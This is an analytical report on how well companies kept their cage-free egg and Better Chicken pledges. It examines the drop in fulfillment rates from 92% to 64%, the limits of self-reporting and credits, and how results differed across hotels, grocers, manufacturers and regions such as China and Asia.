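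But the hotel group's pledge was about the eggs it buys, and 380 of the hens who supply it still live in cages. Faunalytics defines a pledge as fulfilled only when all of a company's eggs come from cage-free farms, and by that definition Lagardère has not fulfilled its pledge in Asia. Credits may also change less than they appear to. If a quarter of the 380 credited hens would have been cage-free anyway, the credits add only 285 cage-free hens. And if the farm sells the same eggs to another company as cage-free, two companies may count the same hens.

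Credits are useful if someone checks for both problems, but a tracker should list credits separately from physical cage-free eggs. Lagardère's report makes this possible. If a company reported only "100% cage-free" with credits included, readers couldn't tell how many of its eggs still came from caged hens.

### Does reporting make companies comply?

Advocates say public reporting helps. Sarfas calls it "a highly effective framework" for meeting welfare goals on time, and Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack 2022 Report* (2022) claims that the tracker "has driven welfare improvements". Neither statement comes with a comparison between companies that reported and similar ones that did not.

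A finding that companies that report keep more of their pledges would be weak evidence that reporting helps, because a company that is 95% of the way to its target has more reason to publish its progress than one at 20%. Radisson published low figures and still appeared among the worst companies in its sector, according to Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. Radisson had also removed its deadline, so its reporting may not be why it appeared there, but another hotel group could easily conclude that publishing low figures doesn't help.

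Public reporting and progress may also share a cause. Campaigners sometimes agree to take down their material against a company if it reports publicly, and the same campaign may have persuaded the company to change its suppliers. Laws and local supply also affect progress. *Hotels, Eggs, and the Corporate Capture of Animal Advocacy* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), a hostile account of these campaigns, summarizes a hotel-industry report that found cage-free buying was further along where regulation and supply chains were more developed.

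IHG's figures fit that explanation. The group reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free standard in 2025 and that none of its hotels in Greater China did, according to LiveNews.co.nz. The same company made the pledge and published both numbers, so reporting cannot account for the difference. Unilever published a cage-free figure of 7% for Asia and Oceania in 2023, and has since said it will end its pledge to go fully cage-free worldwide. *Fair and Fowl* criticized Puratos in 2025 for failing to report. By May 2026, Puratos had published a figure of 35% on its website, blamed bird flu, supply shortages and other factors, and set a new 2030 target that excludes South America. Reporting was not enough in any of these cases, though the companies might have done even less without it.

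To find out whether reporting itself helps, researchers would need to know what non-reporting companies buy, which they could learn from supplier records or confidential audits. Compassion in World Farming could then choose at random which companies to add to EggTrack first, and compare their purchases two years later with those of the companies still waiting. If randomizing is impractical, researchers could study companies that had to start reporting for reasons unrelated to their eggs, such as a new disclosure law. Companies that began reporting when only 20% of their eggs were cage-free would also be informative, since they didn't start reporting because they were doing well. No one appears to have tried any of these approaches.

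The advocates' best argument is that yearly figures let campaigners act before a deadline passes, while companies still have time to build barns. Without figures, campaigners can do little until it is too late. This argument holds even if reporting does not change a company's behavior by itself. A year before the 2025 deadline, Compassion in World Farming was labeling European companies "At Risk" if they seemed likely to miss it. Campaigners can also target companies for failing to report. The Humane League's brief campaign against Hilton in 2019 began after the company refused to disclose where it had fallen behind, and Truthout's *Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability* describes groups pressing companies that had passed their deadlines without reporting, partly to set a standard for companies with later deadlines.

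This is plausible, and it would partly make up for the leverage campaigners lose when a company signs. But it works only if someone has the time and money to act on the figures. In October 2026, more than fifty advocates gathered in Bangkok to protest against ten companies, including IHG and Unilever, that had not confirmed meeting their pledges in Asia. The advocates could quote the companies' own reports, but by then the deadline had passed ten months earlier.

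## How many cage-free pledges were fulfilled

Companies fulfilled more than nine in ten of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024. More than 1,000 further pledges came due in 2025. By February 2, 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of all the pledges that had come due, and probably about a third of those due in 2025.

### From 92% to 64%

By April 2022, companies had fulfilled 88% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2021, up from 85% in the previous year's count, according to the Open Wing Alliance. An Open Wing Alliance press release (2023) put the rate at 89% for pledges due by 2022. The rate was again 89% in April 2024, for pledges due by 2023, according to The Humane League's *At 89%, the cage-free policy fulfillment rate is still holding strong*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported that the rate reached 92% in July 2025 for pledges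 due by 2024, in a count that included 1,147 companies.

Results like these made advocates confident about 2025. In its 2022 report, the alliance wrote that it expected companies to fulfill every pledge due by 2025 on time. When the rate reached 92%, Sarfas wrote that this record "bodes well" for caged hens. In October 2025, the Open Wing Alliance published a press release headlined "Majority Of Global Companies Reach 2025 Cage-Free Goals".

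Less than four months later, the fulfillment rate for pledges due by 2025 was 64% in the alliance's own database, according to Faunalytics. Companies had by then fulfilled 93% of the pledges due by 2024, so the whole drop came from those due in 2025.

### About a third of the 2025 pledges

Faunalytics does not give a separate rate for the 2025 pledges, but the two published rates imply that companies had fulfilled 32% of them, assuming that 1,147 pledges were due by 2024 and 1,050 in 2025. Companies had fulfilled 64% of all 2,197 pledges, which is 1,406, and 93% of those due by 2024, which is 1,067. That leaves 339 fulfilled pledges among the 1,050 due in 2025.

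The group sizes are the weak point in this calculation. The Humane League says that "over 1,000" pledges were due in 2025, without giving an exact number. The figure of 1,147, published in 2025, is also doubtful. In April 2024, The Humane League reported that companies had fulfilled 1,201 pledges due by 2023. If that was 89% of the group, about 1,350 pledges had come due. More deadlines passed over the next year, so the 2025 figure should have been higher than 1,350.

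Neither announcement explains the difference. The most likely reason is that the 2024 figure counts pledges and the 2025 figure counts companies. Some companies, such as the supermarket group Carrefour, have several entries in ChickenWatch. Some pledges may also have been removed from the database.

There is a discrepancy in the other direction too. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*, which carries the alliance's 2025 announcement, says that more pledges were due at the end of 2025 than in all previous years combined. This would require at least 1,147 pledges due in 2025, and probably more. The result changes as follows:

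| Pledges due by 2024 | Pledges due in 2025 | Share of 2025 pledges fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 1,050 | 27% |
| 1,147 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 1,147 | 1,050 | 32% |
| 1,147 | 1,147 | 35% |

Rounding in the published rates could move each result by about two percentage points, but none of these assumptions brings the share close to half. That would require about 2,400 pledges to have come due in 2025, and The Humane League's figures suggest that fewer than half that many did. So the October headline cannot have been true of the 2025 pledges as a whole, though it may have referred only to the companies the alliance ranked in that report.

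A third is probably too low as a final figure. Faunalytics used data from February 2, less than five weeks after the deadline, whereas the alliance took its earlier counts between April and July. Many companies publish their progress once a year, so some that finished in December had probably not announced it yet. EggTrack's rate for its own, smaller set of 2025 pledges is 48%. If companies have now fulfilled half of all the 2025 pledges, the overall rate would be about 72%, still 20 points below the rate advocates celebrated in the summer of 2025.

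Sarfas had promised that the next yearly report would show which companies met the 2025 deadline, but the alliance does not appear to have published a worldwide rate since February. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a summary of a Humane League report from May, still gives a rate of 92% for pledges due by 2024. That figure is correct but excludes pledges due in 2025, a deadline most companies had just missed.

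### Why the earlier rates were so high

Some early pledges evidently announced changes that companies had already made. The first 97 entries in ChickenWatch include 14 cage-free pledges labeled "Reporting Fulfilled". Eight of the 14 have a deadline in the same year as the pledge or earlier. For instance, the Colombian chain Jeno's Pizza has a pledge dated March 2018 with a deadline of 2017, and according to its entry, it has been cage-free since 2017. An entry like this can never count as a missed deadline, and it raises the fulfillment rate for the early years.

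These 97 entries are not a random sample, so eight out of 14 may not be typical of the whole database. But even among real promises, companies that could switch easily had less reason to ask for ten years. A hotel group with a few suppliers in Germany might choose a deadline two years away, while a supermarket chain with thousands of stores would choose 2025. If so, the companies most likely to keep their pledges chose the early deadlines, and the 92% rate for pledges due by 2024 was not good evidence about the pledges due in 2025.

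Postponed deadlines may have made the difference larger. *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments* gives several early examples. Burger King promised in 2012 to go cage-free by 2017 and later moved the date to 2025. The retailer Woolworths promised in 2013 to do so by 2018, then quietly extended its deadline to 2025. If a tracker replaces the old date with the new one, a late company moves from the early group to the 2025 group. This makes the early group's fulfillment rate look higher than it was and adds companies that have already missed a deadline to the 2025 group.

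The 92% includes pledges fulfilled late, so it can't confirm Sarfas's statement that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines were on time. For example, the food company Danone had a pledge due in 2019. According to its ChickenWatch entry, it has been cage-free since 2021, and the entry has the same "Reporting Fulfilled" label that a company gets for meeting its deadline. Counting late fulfillment makes sense because the hens are out of their cages either way, but it means the 64% for 2025 is low partly because companies have had so little time to finish late.

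### When a pledge leaves the count

The fulfillment rate for pledges due by 2025 could also rise without any more hens leaving their cages. On the assumptions used above, companies have fulfilled 1,406 of 2,197 pledges, or 64%. If 200 companies that missed the deadline moved it to 2030 and trackers accepted the new date, the rate would rise to 1,406 of 1,997, or 70%.

Like Radisson, Kraft Heinz has changed its pledge. Its earlier pledge covered the whole world, but the policy it issued in September 2026 promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, the company will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs", according to LiveNews.co.nz. The Humane League found that some American food-service companies had deleted their cage-free policies.

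A tracker could treat Kraft Heinz's pledge as broken, as fulfilled in two regions or as a new and smaller pledge, and each choice would give a different fulfillment rate. The alliance does not say in its yearly announcements which it would choose. ChickenWatch labels at least one pledge, a broiler pledge by the British restaurant chain Belgo, simply as "Closed". The fairest method would be to group every pledge by its original deadline and record later changes separately. The alliance could then report how many of the original 2025 pledges companies had fulfilled by the end of 2025, the end of 2026 and so on.

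Self-reporting causes a different error, since a company may make partial progress sound complete. Hilton had promised to be cage-free by 2017. When Bloomberg asked, the company named four hotel brands that were entirely cage-free, at least in the United States. Šimčikas noticed that the list left out Hilton Hotels & Resorts, which the pledge also covered. A tracker that compares the company's answer with the original pledge will catch this omission, which someone reading only the answer would probably miss.

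### Counting companies and counting hens

Giving every company equal weight can badly distort fulfillment rates. Suppose three companies promise to go cage-free. A bakery chain buys the eggs of 20,000 hens, a hotel group those of 80,000 and a supermarket chain those of 900,000. The bakery chain and the hotel group switch all their eggs on time, while the supermarket chain switches 30%. The fulfillment rate would then be two-thirds, even though only 37% of the hens are cage-free.

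Two of the three companies have fulfilled their pledges, so the rate by company is 67%. But those two buy from only 100,000 of the million hens, so the rate by hens is 10%. Even counting the supermarket's 270,000 cage-free hens, only 37% of the hens are out of cages. The rate by company can also be lower than the rate by hens. If only the supermarket had fulfilled its pledge, the rate would be 33% by company and 90% by hens.

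Over 300 companies had made American cage-free pledges by 2019, but Bollard estimated that year that the eight largest egg buyers reporting progress accounted for about 105 million of the 240 million hens covered. Retailers of all sizes accounted for 81% of the eggs covered.

Several of the largest buyers fell short. Walmart stores were at 30% cage-free just after the deadline, and Kroger also missed its original 2025 target, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. So in the United States, the companies that have completely fulfilled their pledges probably account for a much smaller share of pledged hens than of pledging companies.

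But fulfillment rates can also understate progress, because they ignore everything short of 100%. Costco was at 97% in fiscal 2022, yet its pledge would count as unfulfilled, just like that of a company at 0%. A rate that weighted companies by number of hens and counted partial progress would avoid both problems. Nobody seems to have published a global rate of this kind, and it would be difficult to calculate because many companies don't disclose how many eggs they buy.

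### How far the American flock has come

The share of all US hens that live outside cages is a rough substitute for a count of fulfilled pledges. It includes partial progress and does not depend on food companies' own reports.

About 6% of US hens, or 17 million, were cage-free in 2015. By August 2019 the share was 20%, or 67 million. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) *Egg Markets Overview* (2026) put it at 46.4% in March 2026, and The Humane League put it at 48% in May. On July 1, the USDA (2026) counted about 149 million cage-free hens, including 22 million on organic farms.

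Šimčikas estimated that meeting all the American pledges would take 223 million cage-free hens, or 72% of the flock. Caputo and colleagues estimated about 75%, which includes the hens needed to comply with state laws. By the lower estimate, the country had to add 206 million cage-free hens after 2015 to meet the pledges. It had added 132 million by July 2026, which left it 74 million short.

That is 64% of the way, which matches the worldwide fulfillment rate only by coincidence. The US figure is based on hens, including those that supply companies with no pledge, while the worldwide rate is based on pledges. Still, the US figure suggests that the pledges did not fail as badly in the United States as the results for Walmart and Kroger alone might imply.

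It is harder to tell how much of this growth the pledges caused. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years, in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens in cage-free housing, after accounting for cage-free laws. If that average held for the United States, 300 pledges would explain about 10 points of a 40-point rise. This is probably too low, because some US pledges came from companies much larger than was typical in the study, such as Walmart. But the pledges did not cause all of the growth, because some shoppers were buying cage-free eggs anyway and state laws required many farms to change.

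Companies also don't seem to have rushed to meet the deadline. The cage-free share rose only from 45.7% in the summer of 2025 to 46.4% in March 2026. It would have jumped toward 75% if the big supermarket chains had switched together in January 2026, as they had informally planned.

According to Faunalytics, only 16% of hens worldwide are cage-free. This is compatible with a 64% fulfillment rate because many eggs never pass through a company that made a pledge. In India, for example, street vendors and other informal sellers handle much of the supply.

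### The early forecasts

Founders Pledge's 2018 estimate of 60% for cage-free pledges at first looks close to the February 2026 figure of 64%. The evaluators deserve some credit. In EggTrack's European report for 2018, companies had reported success on 74 of the 76 pledges already due, or 97%, and projecting that rate forward would have been far too optimistic.

But the 64% includes many pledges that were already due, and often already fulfilled, when Founders Pledge made its estimate. It was harder to predict whether companies would fulfill the pledges due later, especially in 2025. For those, 60% looks too high so far. Companies would have to fulfill almost 300 more of the 2025 pledges to reach it. Late fulfillment could still prove the estimate right, since Founders Pledge gave no date by which to judge it.

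Karolina Sarek of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, was more pessimistic. She found that four major food companies had kept only about half of their social-responsibility pledges since 2000. According to Bollard, she concluded in 2019 that just under half of companies making new welfare pledges would follow through. For the 2025 pledges, her estimate is closer to the actual share fulfilled than the 60% estimate, and it will be almost exactly right if late reports raise that share to EggTrack's 48%.

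Animal Charity Evaluators' average of 53% is harder to judge, because its range of 31% to 86% covered most plausible outcomes and because it included broiler pledges, which companies have fulfilled much less often. More broiler pledges are due in 2026, but companies had fulfilled only 6% of those due by 2025, far below even Founders Pledge's pessimistic forecast of 30%.

Like all these estimates, the egg industry's was subjective. In a 2019 survey that Bollard cites, the largest American egg producers said they expected most of the country's hens to still be in cages in 2025. Producers had an interest in making the pledges look unrealistic, but they were right. The share of hens in cages was a few percentage points above half.

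## Which sectors, regions and companies kept their pledges

The worldwide fulfillment rate combines very different results. In the United States, most food manufacturers kept their cage-free pledges, while several of the largest grocers fell far short. Some hotel groups have nearly fulfilled theirs in North America and Europe but have hardly started in parts of Asia and Africa.

### Manufacturers and caterers

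The Humane League published scorecards for two American sectors in 2026, food service in May and manufacturing in September. *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (The Humane League, 2026) reports that most manufacturers followed through. Hershey has used only cage-free eggs since 2022 and Campbell's since 2025 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). Hain Celestial, which makes organic foods, finished switching in 2021, and Danone in 2020 or 2021, depending on the tracker. But Land O'Lakes, the baker Flowers Foods and the dairy company HP Hood removed their policies. Ruiz Foods missed its 2025 deadline and reports no progress.

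A company that uses eggs as an ingredient can cover the extra cost of cage-free eggs more easily than one that sells them by the carton. In August 2024, cage-free eggs cost 26 cents a dozen more than conventional eggs in American supermarkets, or about two cents more an egg. At that difference, a restaurant that puts one egg in a $4 breakfast sandwich could cover the cost by raising the price about half a percent. A grocer, whose customers compare prices, would have to raise the price of a $3 dozen by almost 9%.

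Manufacturers can also use fewer eggs. Conagra, PepsiCo and CJ Schwan's all cited new recipes as a step toward their targets, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Egg substitutes can now bind snack bars and stop salad dressings from separating. A company that halves its egg use needs only half as many cage-free eggs to reach 100%, so some of the manufacturers' success does not put more hens in cage-free barns.

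Bakers seem to find it harder to switch to cage-free eggs than makers of chocolate or soup do, probably because bakers use more eggs. Besides Flowers Foods, examples include Puratos, which has reached only 35% cage-free, and Grupo Bimbo, which LiveNews.co.nz puts at 46% in North America in 2025, ten years after its pledge. But the Open Wing Alliance named Groupe Pasquier, a French brioche maker, as its leading manufacturer in 2025. French companies can buy cage-free eggs easily, which may matter more than how many eggs they use.

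*2026 Eggsposé* (Fergus, 2026) argues that companies that run cafeterias for hospitals, universities and stadiums have less excuse than any others for not keeping their cage-free pledges. Their contracts last for years, so they know roughly how many meals they will serve and can offer egg suppliers a steady order. Five of them have fulfilled their pledges: HHS in 2017, Creative Dining in 2019, Whitsons and Quest in 2020, and Thompson Hospitality in 2021. But AVI Foodsystems, Guest Services, Genuine Foods and Southern Foodservice, which presumably had similar contracts, deleted their cage-free policies.

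All five successes came before bird flu hit American egg farms in 2022, and all five companies are much smaller than Aramark, one of the largest in the industry. Aramark's eggs were 77% cage-free in the United States in 2025 and 83% in Europe. These figures exclude eggs in ready-made ingredients, which its pledge did not cover.

### Restaurants and grocers

Fast-food chains have an advantage because they serve the same menu everywhere and buy centrally. Franchisees own most McDonald's restaurants but use approved suppliers, so head office could change the eggs for all of them at once.

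Some chains have not kept their pledges. Inspire Brands owns both Arby's, which met its pledge in 2020, and Dunkin', where only about 30% of the eggs on American breakfast sandwiches were cage-free, according to the company's 2022 report. Arby's mainly sells roast beef, while eggs are a large part of Dunkin's breakfast menu. Inspire's website no longer mentions its global pledge. In 2024, The Humane League also listed Wendy's, Burger King and Chick-fil-A as behind, though they may have caught up since.

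According to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), the 2026 series will cover food service, packaged goods and restaurants. It leaves out grocers, which sell more than half of American eggs, and so makes the American record look better than it is. Walmart stores, Kroger and Target all fell short. Costco and Sam's Club did better, which may be because warehouse clubs stock fewer products and can drop caged eggs without leaving as many gaps on the shelf. This is a guess, but it would explain how Sam's Club got so far ahead of Walmart stores under the same owner.

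### Managed and franchised hotels

Hotels also use eggs as an ingredient, and few guests choose a hotel for its eggs. Yet many of the best-known hotel groups missed their 2025 deadlines. Caputo and Sun (2026), both of Michigan State University, give the most detailed account of why in *Global Cage-Free Markets*. Caputo also led the earlier study of American egg producers.

In December 2025, Caputo and Sun interviewed 12 professionals at seven hotel groups, half of them in charge of sustainability and most of the others in purchasing. They also interviewed three animal-welfare groups, analyzed confidential purchasing data from hotel companies and examined nine countries: France, the United States, Brazil, Mexico, China, Japan, India, Indonesia and Morocco. The World Sustainable Hospitality Alliance, an industry body, commissioned the study, and its members supplied the purchasing data. Outsiders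 can't check those figures because Caputo and Sun published only averages and ranges.

A hotel brand manages some hotels itself, usually for another owner, and franchises others, which pay to use its name. Managed hotels in North America, Europe and Oceania are often 80% to 90% cage-free or better, but franchised hotels in North America and Oceania typically reach only 30% to 50%. Caputo and Sun found gaps of 20 to 50 percentage points between managed and franchised hotels in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia.

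A hotel group's head office can see what its managed hotels buy and often sets their purchasing rules. It can offer cage-free eggs to franchisees, but often can't make them buy the eggs. Some groups have removed caged eggs from the catalogs their hotels order from, and the hotels then bought more cage-free eggs. Others have made cage-free eggs a brand standard, which hotels must meet to use the brand's name.

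The gap between managed and franchised hotels was small or absent in continental Europe and China, probably for opposite reasons. In Europe, cage-free eggs are plentiful and cost hotels only about 10% more, so franchisees have little reason to avoid them. In China, managed hotels have also made little progress.

Room prices may also partly explain why Caputo and Sun found that franchised hotels lag behind managed ones. Economy hotels are often franchises, and many include breakfast in the room rate, so they cannot easily charge guests more for better eggs.

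### Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa

The hotel study also gives the best regional comparison, although it covers only one sector.

| Region | Cage-free share of hotels' eggs | Extra cost of cage-free eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Often above 90% | About 10% |
| United States | Often above 80% in managed hotels, 30–50% in franchised ones | 20–35% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 20–60% in much of the region | No regional figure |
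| East and Southeast Asia | 0–30% in many countries | Up to 80–300% in developing markets |
| Africa and the Middle East | Near zero in some countries | No regional figure |

Hotels told Caputo and Sun that they struggle to absorb a premium above roughly 50%. If ordinary eggs cost $2 a dozen, cage-free eggs would cost $2.20 at the European premium and $8 at the top of the range for developing markets. At $8, many hotels would refuse to buy cage-free eggs even if their head office had promised to.

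Europe's lead comes partly from laws against cages and partly from supermarkets that had already created demand for cage-free eggs. Caputo and Sun call regulation one of the strongest drivers, and Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reaches the same conclusion in its advice to advocates. But most of the countries that banned cages are rich ones where shoppers were already buying cage-free eggs, so comparing them with other countries cannot isolate the effect of the law.

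Individual companies do not always do better in Europe than in the United States. IHG reports that 79.9% of its European hotels meet its standard, compared with 99.2% of its American ones. But it counts hotels as compliant if they serve no eggs or are in places with cage-free laws, so these figures don't measure how many caged eggs its hotels still buy.

Companies in Latin America made cage-free pledges without national cage bans that would have pushed producers to build supply. In Brazil, for instance, 236 companies have made such pledges. Campaigners told Caputo and Sun that Brazilian producers could convert a barn in about six months with the right incentives, while hotels said many producers still could not supply enough eggs or deliver them reliably. Both could be true, since a farm may have plenty of cage-free eggs but be unable to deliver them to a resort every day.

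Low national production does not always justify missing a pledge. Only about 6% of Mexico's eggs are cage-free, but one hotel group there buys about half its eggs cage-free. Hotels use a small share of any country's eggs, so 6% could more than meet their needs if other buyers did not take it first. The harder problems are getting eggs to the right place at an affordable price and finding cage-free liquid eggs, which large hotel kitchens use but few farms in developing markets supply.

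About 39% of Africa's eggs come from hens outside cages, but most of these hens live in small backyard flocks, which cannot provide the volume or the food-safety records that international hotels require. In Morocco, 36 companies pledged to use only cage-free eggs by 2025, although the country had no reported cage-free production. Many were probably global companies whose worldwide pledges included Morocco.

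Results in Asia were poor before the deadline. For *New Report Urges Action as Companies Fall Behind* (2024), Sinergia Animal surveyed 78 companies in India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand and judged 50 at risk of missing their pledges. In Japan, 129 companies had a 2025 target, but cage-free eggs still make up only 1.12% of the market, according to Uehara-Cavalier's *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (2026). Caputo and Sun put the cage-free share of Japanese production at 8%, probably because they use a broader definition. Cage-free sales in Greater Tokyo have roughly doubled in four years, but from a very low base.

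### Could the hotels have done more?

Caputo and Sun conclude that hotel companies "are not responsible for creating cage-free supply" and could not create it alone. It is plausible that they could not create it alone, since all of food service uses only about 12% of American eggs. The claim about responsibility is a judgment about who should bear the cost, and purchasing data can't settle it. But the companies chose to promise cage-free eggs in countries where those eggs were scarce.

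The campaigners in the study said that many hotel groups made pledges between 2016 and 2018 but began serious work only in the last year or two, after the pandemic. Some local hotels did not know that their company had made a pledge. The hotel groups regarded 80% or 90% by 2030 as more realistic than 100%. *Sustainability Requires More Than Commitments* (Manzanares, 2026), a reply written for Mercy For Animals, blames companies that delayed for years and points to progress by Best Western and Lagardère in parts of Asia.

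Comparing companies in the same country is a better test than either side's account. In Thailand, Hilton reports that more than 95% of the eggs at its managed hotels are cage-free, and Accor says that 80% of its hotels there serve only cage-free eggs. Six hotel groups, including Aman, Capella and Mandarin Oriental, have completed the switch in Thailand, according to a Sustainable Food Business article on a 2025 scorecard of 59 groups. Buyers in Thailand can therefore get cage-free eggs if they look for them and can pay. Several of the six are luxury chains, for which the price of an egg hardly matters. Hilton and Accor also run cheaper hotels, so their results are stronger evidence against the groups that blame supply.

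### Producers and buyers in China

China has more laying hens than any other country, about 3.3 billion in 2023. Most companies that promised to use cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not done so, according to *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026), which summarizes Qing Yang and colleagues' interviews with company representatives.

Yang's team had earlier interviewed 15 large egg producers by telephone for *From cages to cage-free*, between March and July 2021. Four used only cages, six used only cage-free systems and five used both. The caged farms kept between 110,000 and 30 million hens, and the cage-free ones kept 12,000 to 300,000. The sample was small and Yang recruited partly through industry contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems farmers face than of how common each problem is.

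Free-range farmers were fairly confident of finding customers. Farmers with indoor barns were less confident because corporate buyers had shown little interest. Indoor barns are the system best suited to supplying a hotel or restaurant chain cheaply, but they produced only about 1% of China's eggs, compared with 9% from free-range farms. The usual figure of 10% cage-free production therefore overstates the supply available to most companies with pledges.

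Farmers also lacked experience with large cage-free barns. Most of those who used only cages thought of cage-free farming as free-range or single-level housing and knew little about aviaries. Others worried about vaccinating loose hens, or found that imported equipment came with advice for a different climate and different breeds. The researchers concluded that getting corporate buyers involved and setting up certification that consumers trust would be the most useful short-term steps.

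Supply has improved since those interviews. Caputo and Sun heard that dozens of Chinese producers now have cage-free systems, and that the largest egg company has opened cage-free facilities that can supply shell and liquid eggs nationwide. Hotels in Greater China can apparently find cage-free eggs now, since Marriott's figure for the region is 59%. IHG's figure of zero is consistent with this, because a hotel could buy 90% cage-free eggs and still fail IHG's standard.

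### What the companies that kept their pledges have in common

Companies seem more likely to fulfill a pledge if they control their own purchasing, buy from few suppliers, earn little of their revenue from eggs and operate where cage-free eggs are easy to buy. The evidence is strongest for local supply, because the same company often keeps its pledge in one country but not in another. Unilever, for example, has fulfilled its pledge in Europe and North America but not in Asia. But companies may have put less effort into Asia for reasons other than supply, since both Unilever and Kraft Heinz describe Europe and North America as their "biggest markets".

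The other features are harder to separate. A company that controls its purchasing can choose to use a few large suppliers, so the number of suppliers may have no effect of its own. McDonald's had central purchasing, a standard menu and a pledge limited to two countries with large egg industries. A global hotel group typically has a different menu and a different distributor in each city, franchisees it can't command, and hotels in countries where cage-free eggs cost twice as much. If each of these differences made McDonald's pledge easier to keep, comparing McDonald's with Marriott can't show which one mattered most.

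Walmart has more control over its purchasing than almost any hotel group, and it operates in a country where nearly half the hens are cage-free. Yet its main stores got only 30% of the way to meeting its pledge, which suggests that control and supply are not enough for a grocer to keep its pledge when its customers compare egg prices.

Some companies dropped their pledges despite favorable conditions. The four American caterers that deleted their policies sold meals rather than cartons of eggs and could plan their orders well in advance, and five of their American competitors had already met their pledges.

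## Pledges on chickens raised for meat

Companies have kept a much smaller share of their pledges on chickens raised for meat than on eggs. By February 2026, they had fulfilled 6% of the Better Chicken Commitments and 64% of the cage-free pledges that were due by 2025. The hardest requirement is switching to slower-growing breeds, which a group of British restaurant companies rejected in 2026.

### The five requirements

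Welfare groups set up the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC) in 2016. Royal Holloway (2023), an English university, lists the European terms in a report on its own progress. A barn may hold at most 30 kilograms of chicken per square meter. It must have at least 50 lux of light, including daylight, and two meters of perches and two kinds of material to peck at for every 1,000 birds. Companies may buy only breeds that are on an approved list or pass a welfare test designed by the RSPCA, a British animal charity. According to Poultry News, slaughterhouses must also stun the birds with gas, and companies must use outside auditors and report publicly every year. Some lists also require compliance with EU welfare law.

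Farmers measure crowding by weight because the birds grow fast. At 38 kilograms per square meter, long a common level in Britain, a barn holds about 15 birds per square meter if each weighs 2.5 kilograms. At 30 kilograms per square meter, it holds 12. A farmer can reduce crowding by putting fewer chicks in the same barn, but a slower-growing breed also needs more time and feed.

UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* cites a comparison in which ordinary broilers reached 2.52 kilograms in 38.7 days and slower-growing ones reached 2.32 kilograms in 44.2 days. Cutting the density from 38 to 30 kilograms per square metre reduces a barn's output by 21%. On the comparison's figures, changing the breed as well brings the reduction to about 30%, because each flock occupies the barn for five or six more days. UKHospitality,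 a trade body that opposes the breed requirement, says each BCC bird also eats 770 grams more feed. Slower-growing birds also yield less breast meat, the part many customers want most.

Researchers at Wageningen, a Dutch university, compared the two systems in six countries and found that the BCC raises farm production costs by about 19%. *“Better Chicken” Is Not Justice For Chickens*, by HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), a blog that opposes all chicken farming, summarizes their results. The BCC also disrupts operations. McKenna explains in *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow* that the industry plans everything from feed deliveries to slaughter lines around birds that reach the same size at the same time.

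Advocates insist on breed requirements because much of the suffering comes from the birds' own growth. McKenna cites the animal scientist John Webster, who observed in the 1990s that about a quarter of the heavy strains were in chronic pain for a third of their lives. Broilers have become much heavier since then.

### Space improved faster than breed

The 6% rate is only 1.5 percentage points higher than the rate for pledges due by 2024, the deadline many American companies had chosen. The true rate may be a little higher, since 76% of the companies with pledges due by 2025 had published nothing. But a company that had met such an expensive standard would have good reason to announce it. If the companies that could switch most easily chose early deadlines, as seems to have happened with eggs, the low rate is a poor sign for the more than 350 pledges due in 2026.

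Compassion in World Farming's yearly ChickenTrack report gives European results for each requirement. The 2025 edition covers 107 companies that together buy more than 794 million chickens a year, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*. Seventy-six of the companies published figures.

| Requirement | Companies at 100% | At 50% or more | Below 10% |
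|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Perches and pecking materials | 9 | Not given | Not given |
| Gas stunning | 8 | Not given | Not given |
| Space | 8 | 17 | 24 |
| Slower-growing breed | At least 3 | 9 | 36, including 17 at 0% |

Companies did worst on the breed requirement, but even without it, at most eight of the 107 could have met the whole standard, because only eight had fully met the space requirement.

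Companies are moving faster on space, though. The number at least halfway to meeting the space requirement rose from eight to 17 in a year, and the average for the British companies rose from 38% to 68%. The bakery chain Greggs went from 65% to 100%. On breed, Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket, stood out by going from 14% to 100% in a year, and it now meets the whole standard.

### Sainsbury's and KFC

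In 2010, Sainsbury's made a pledge covering space, daylight, pecking materials and a slower-growing breed, all by 2015. It abandoned the pledge in 2018, saying it now preferred to measure the birds' health and let farmers choose their methods. The Grocer reported the company's claim that hock marks, which are sores on the birds' legs, had fallen by 55%. Tracey Jones of Compassion in World Farming replied that such improvements were not enough for fast-growing birds in crowded barns. Waitrose and Marks & Spencer, which had won the same award as Sainsbury's, kept their pledges.

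In 2023, Sainsbury's met the space part of its promise eight years late by adopting the limit of 30 kilograms per square meter. Seven other supermarkets followed. But The Grocer's *Supermarkets reluctant to sign up to Better Chicken Commitment, NGO warns* reports Compassion's complaint that supermarkets are unwilling to invest in slower-growing breeds.

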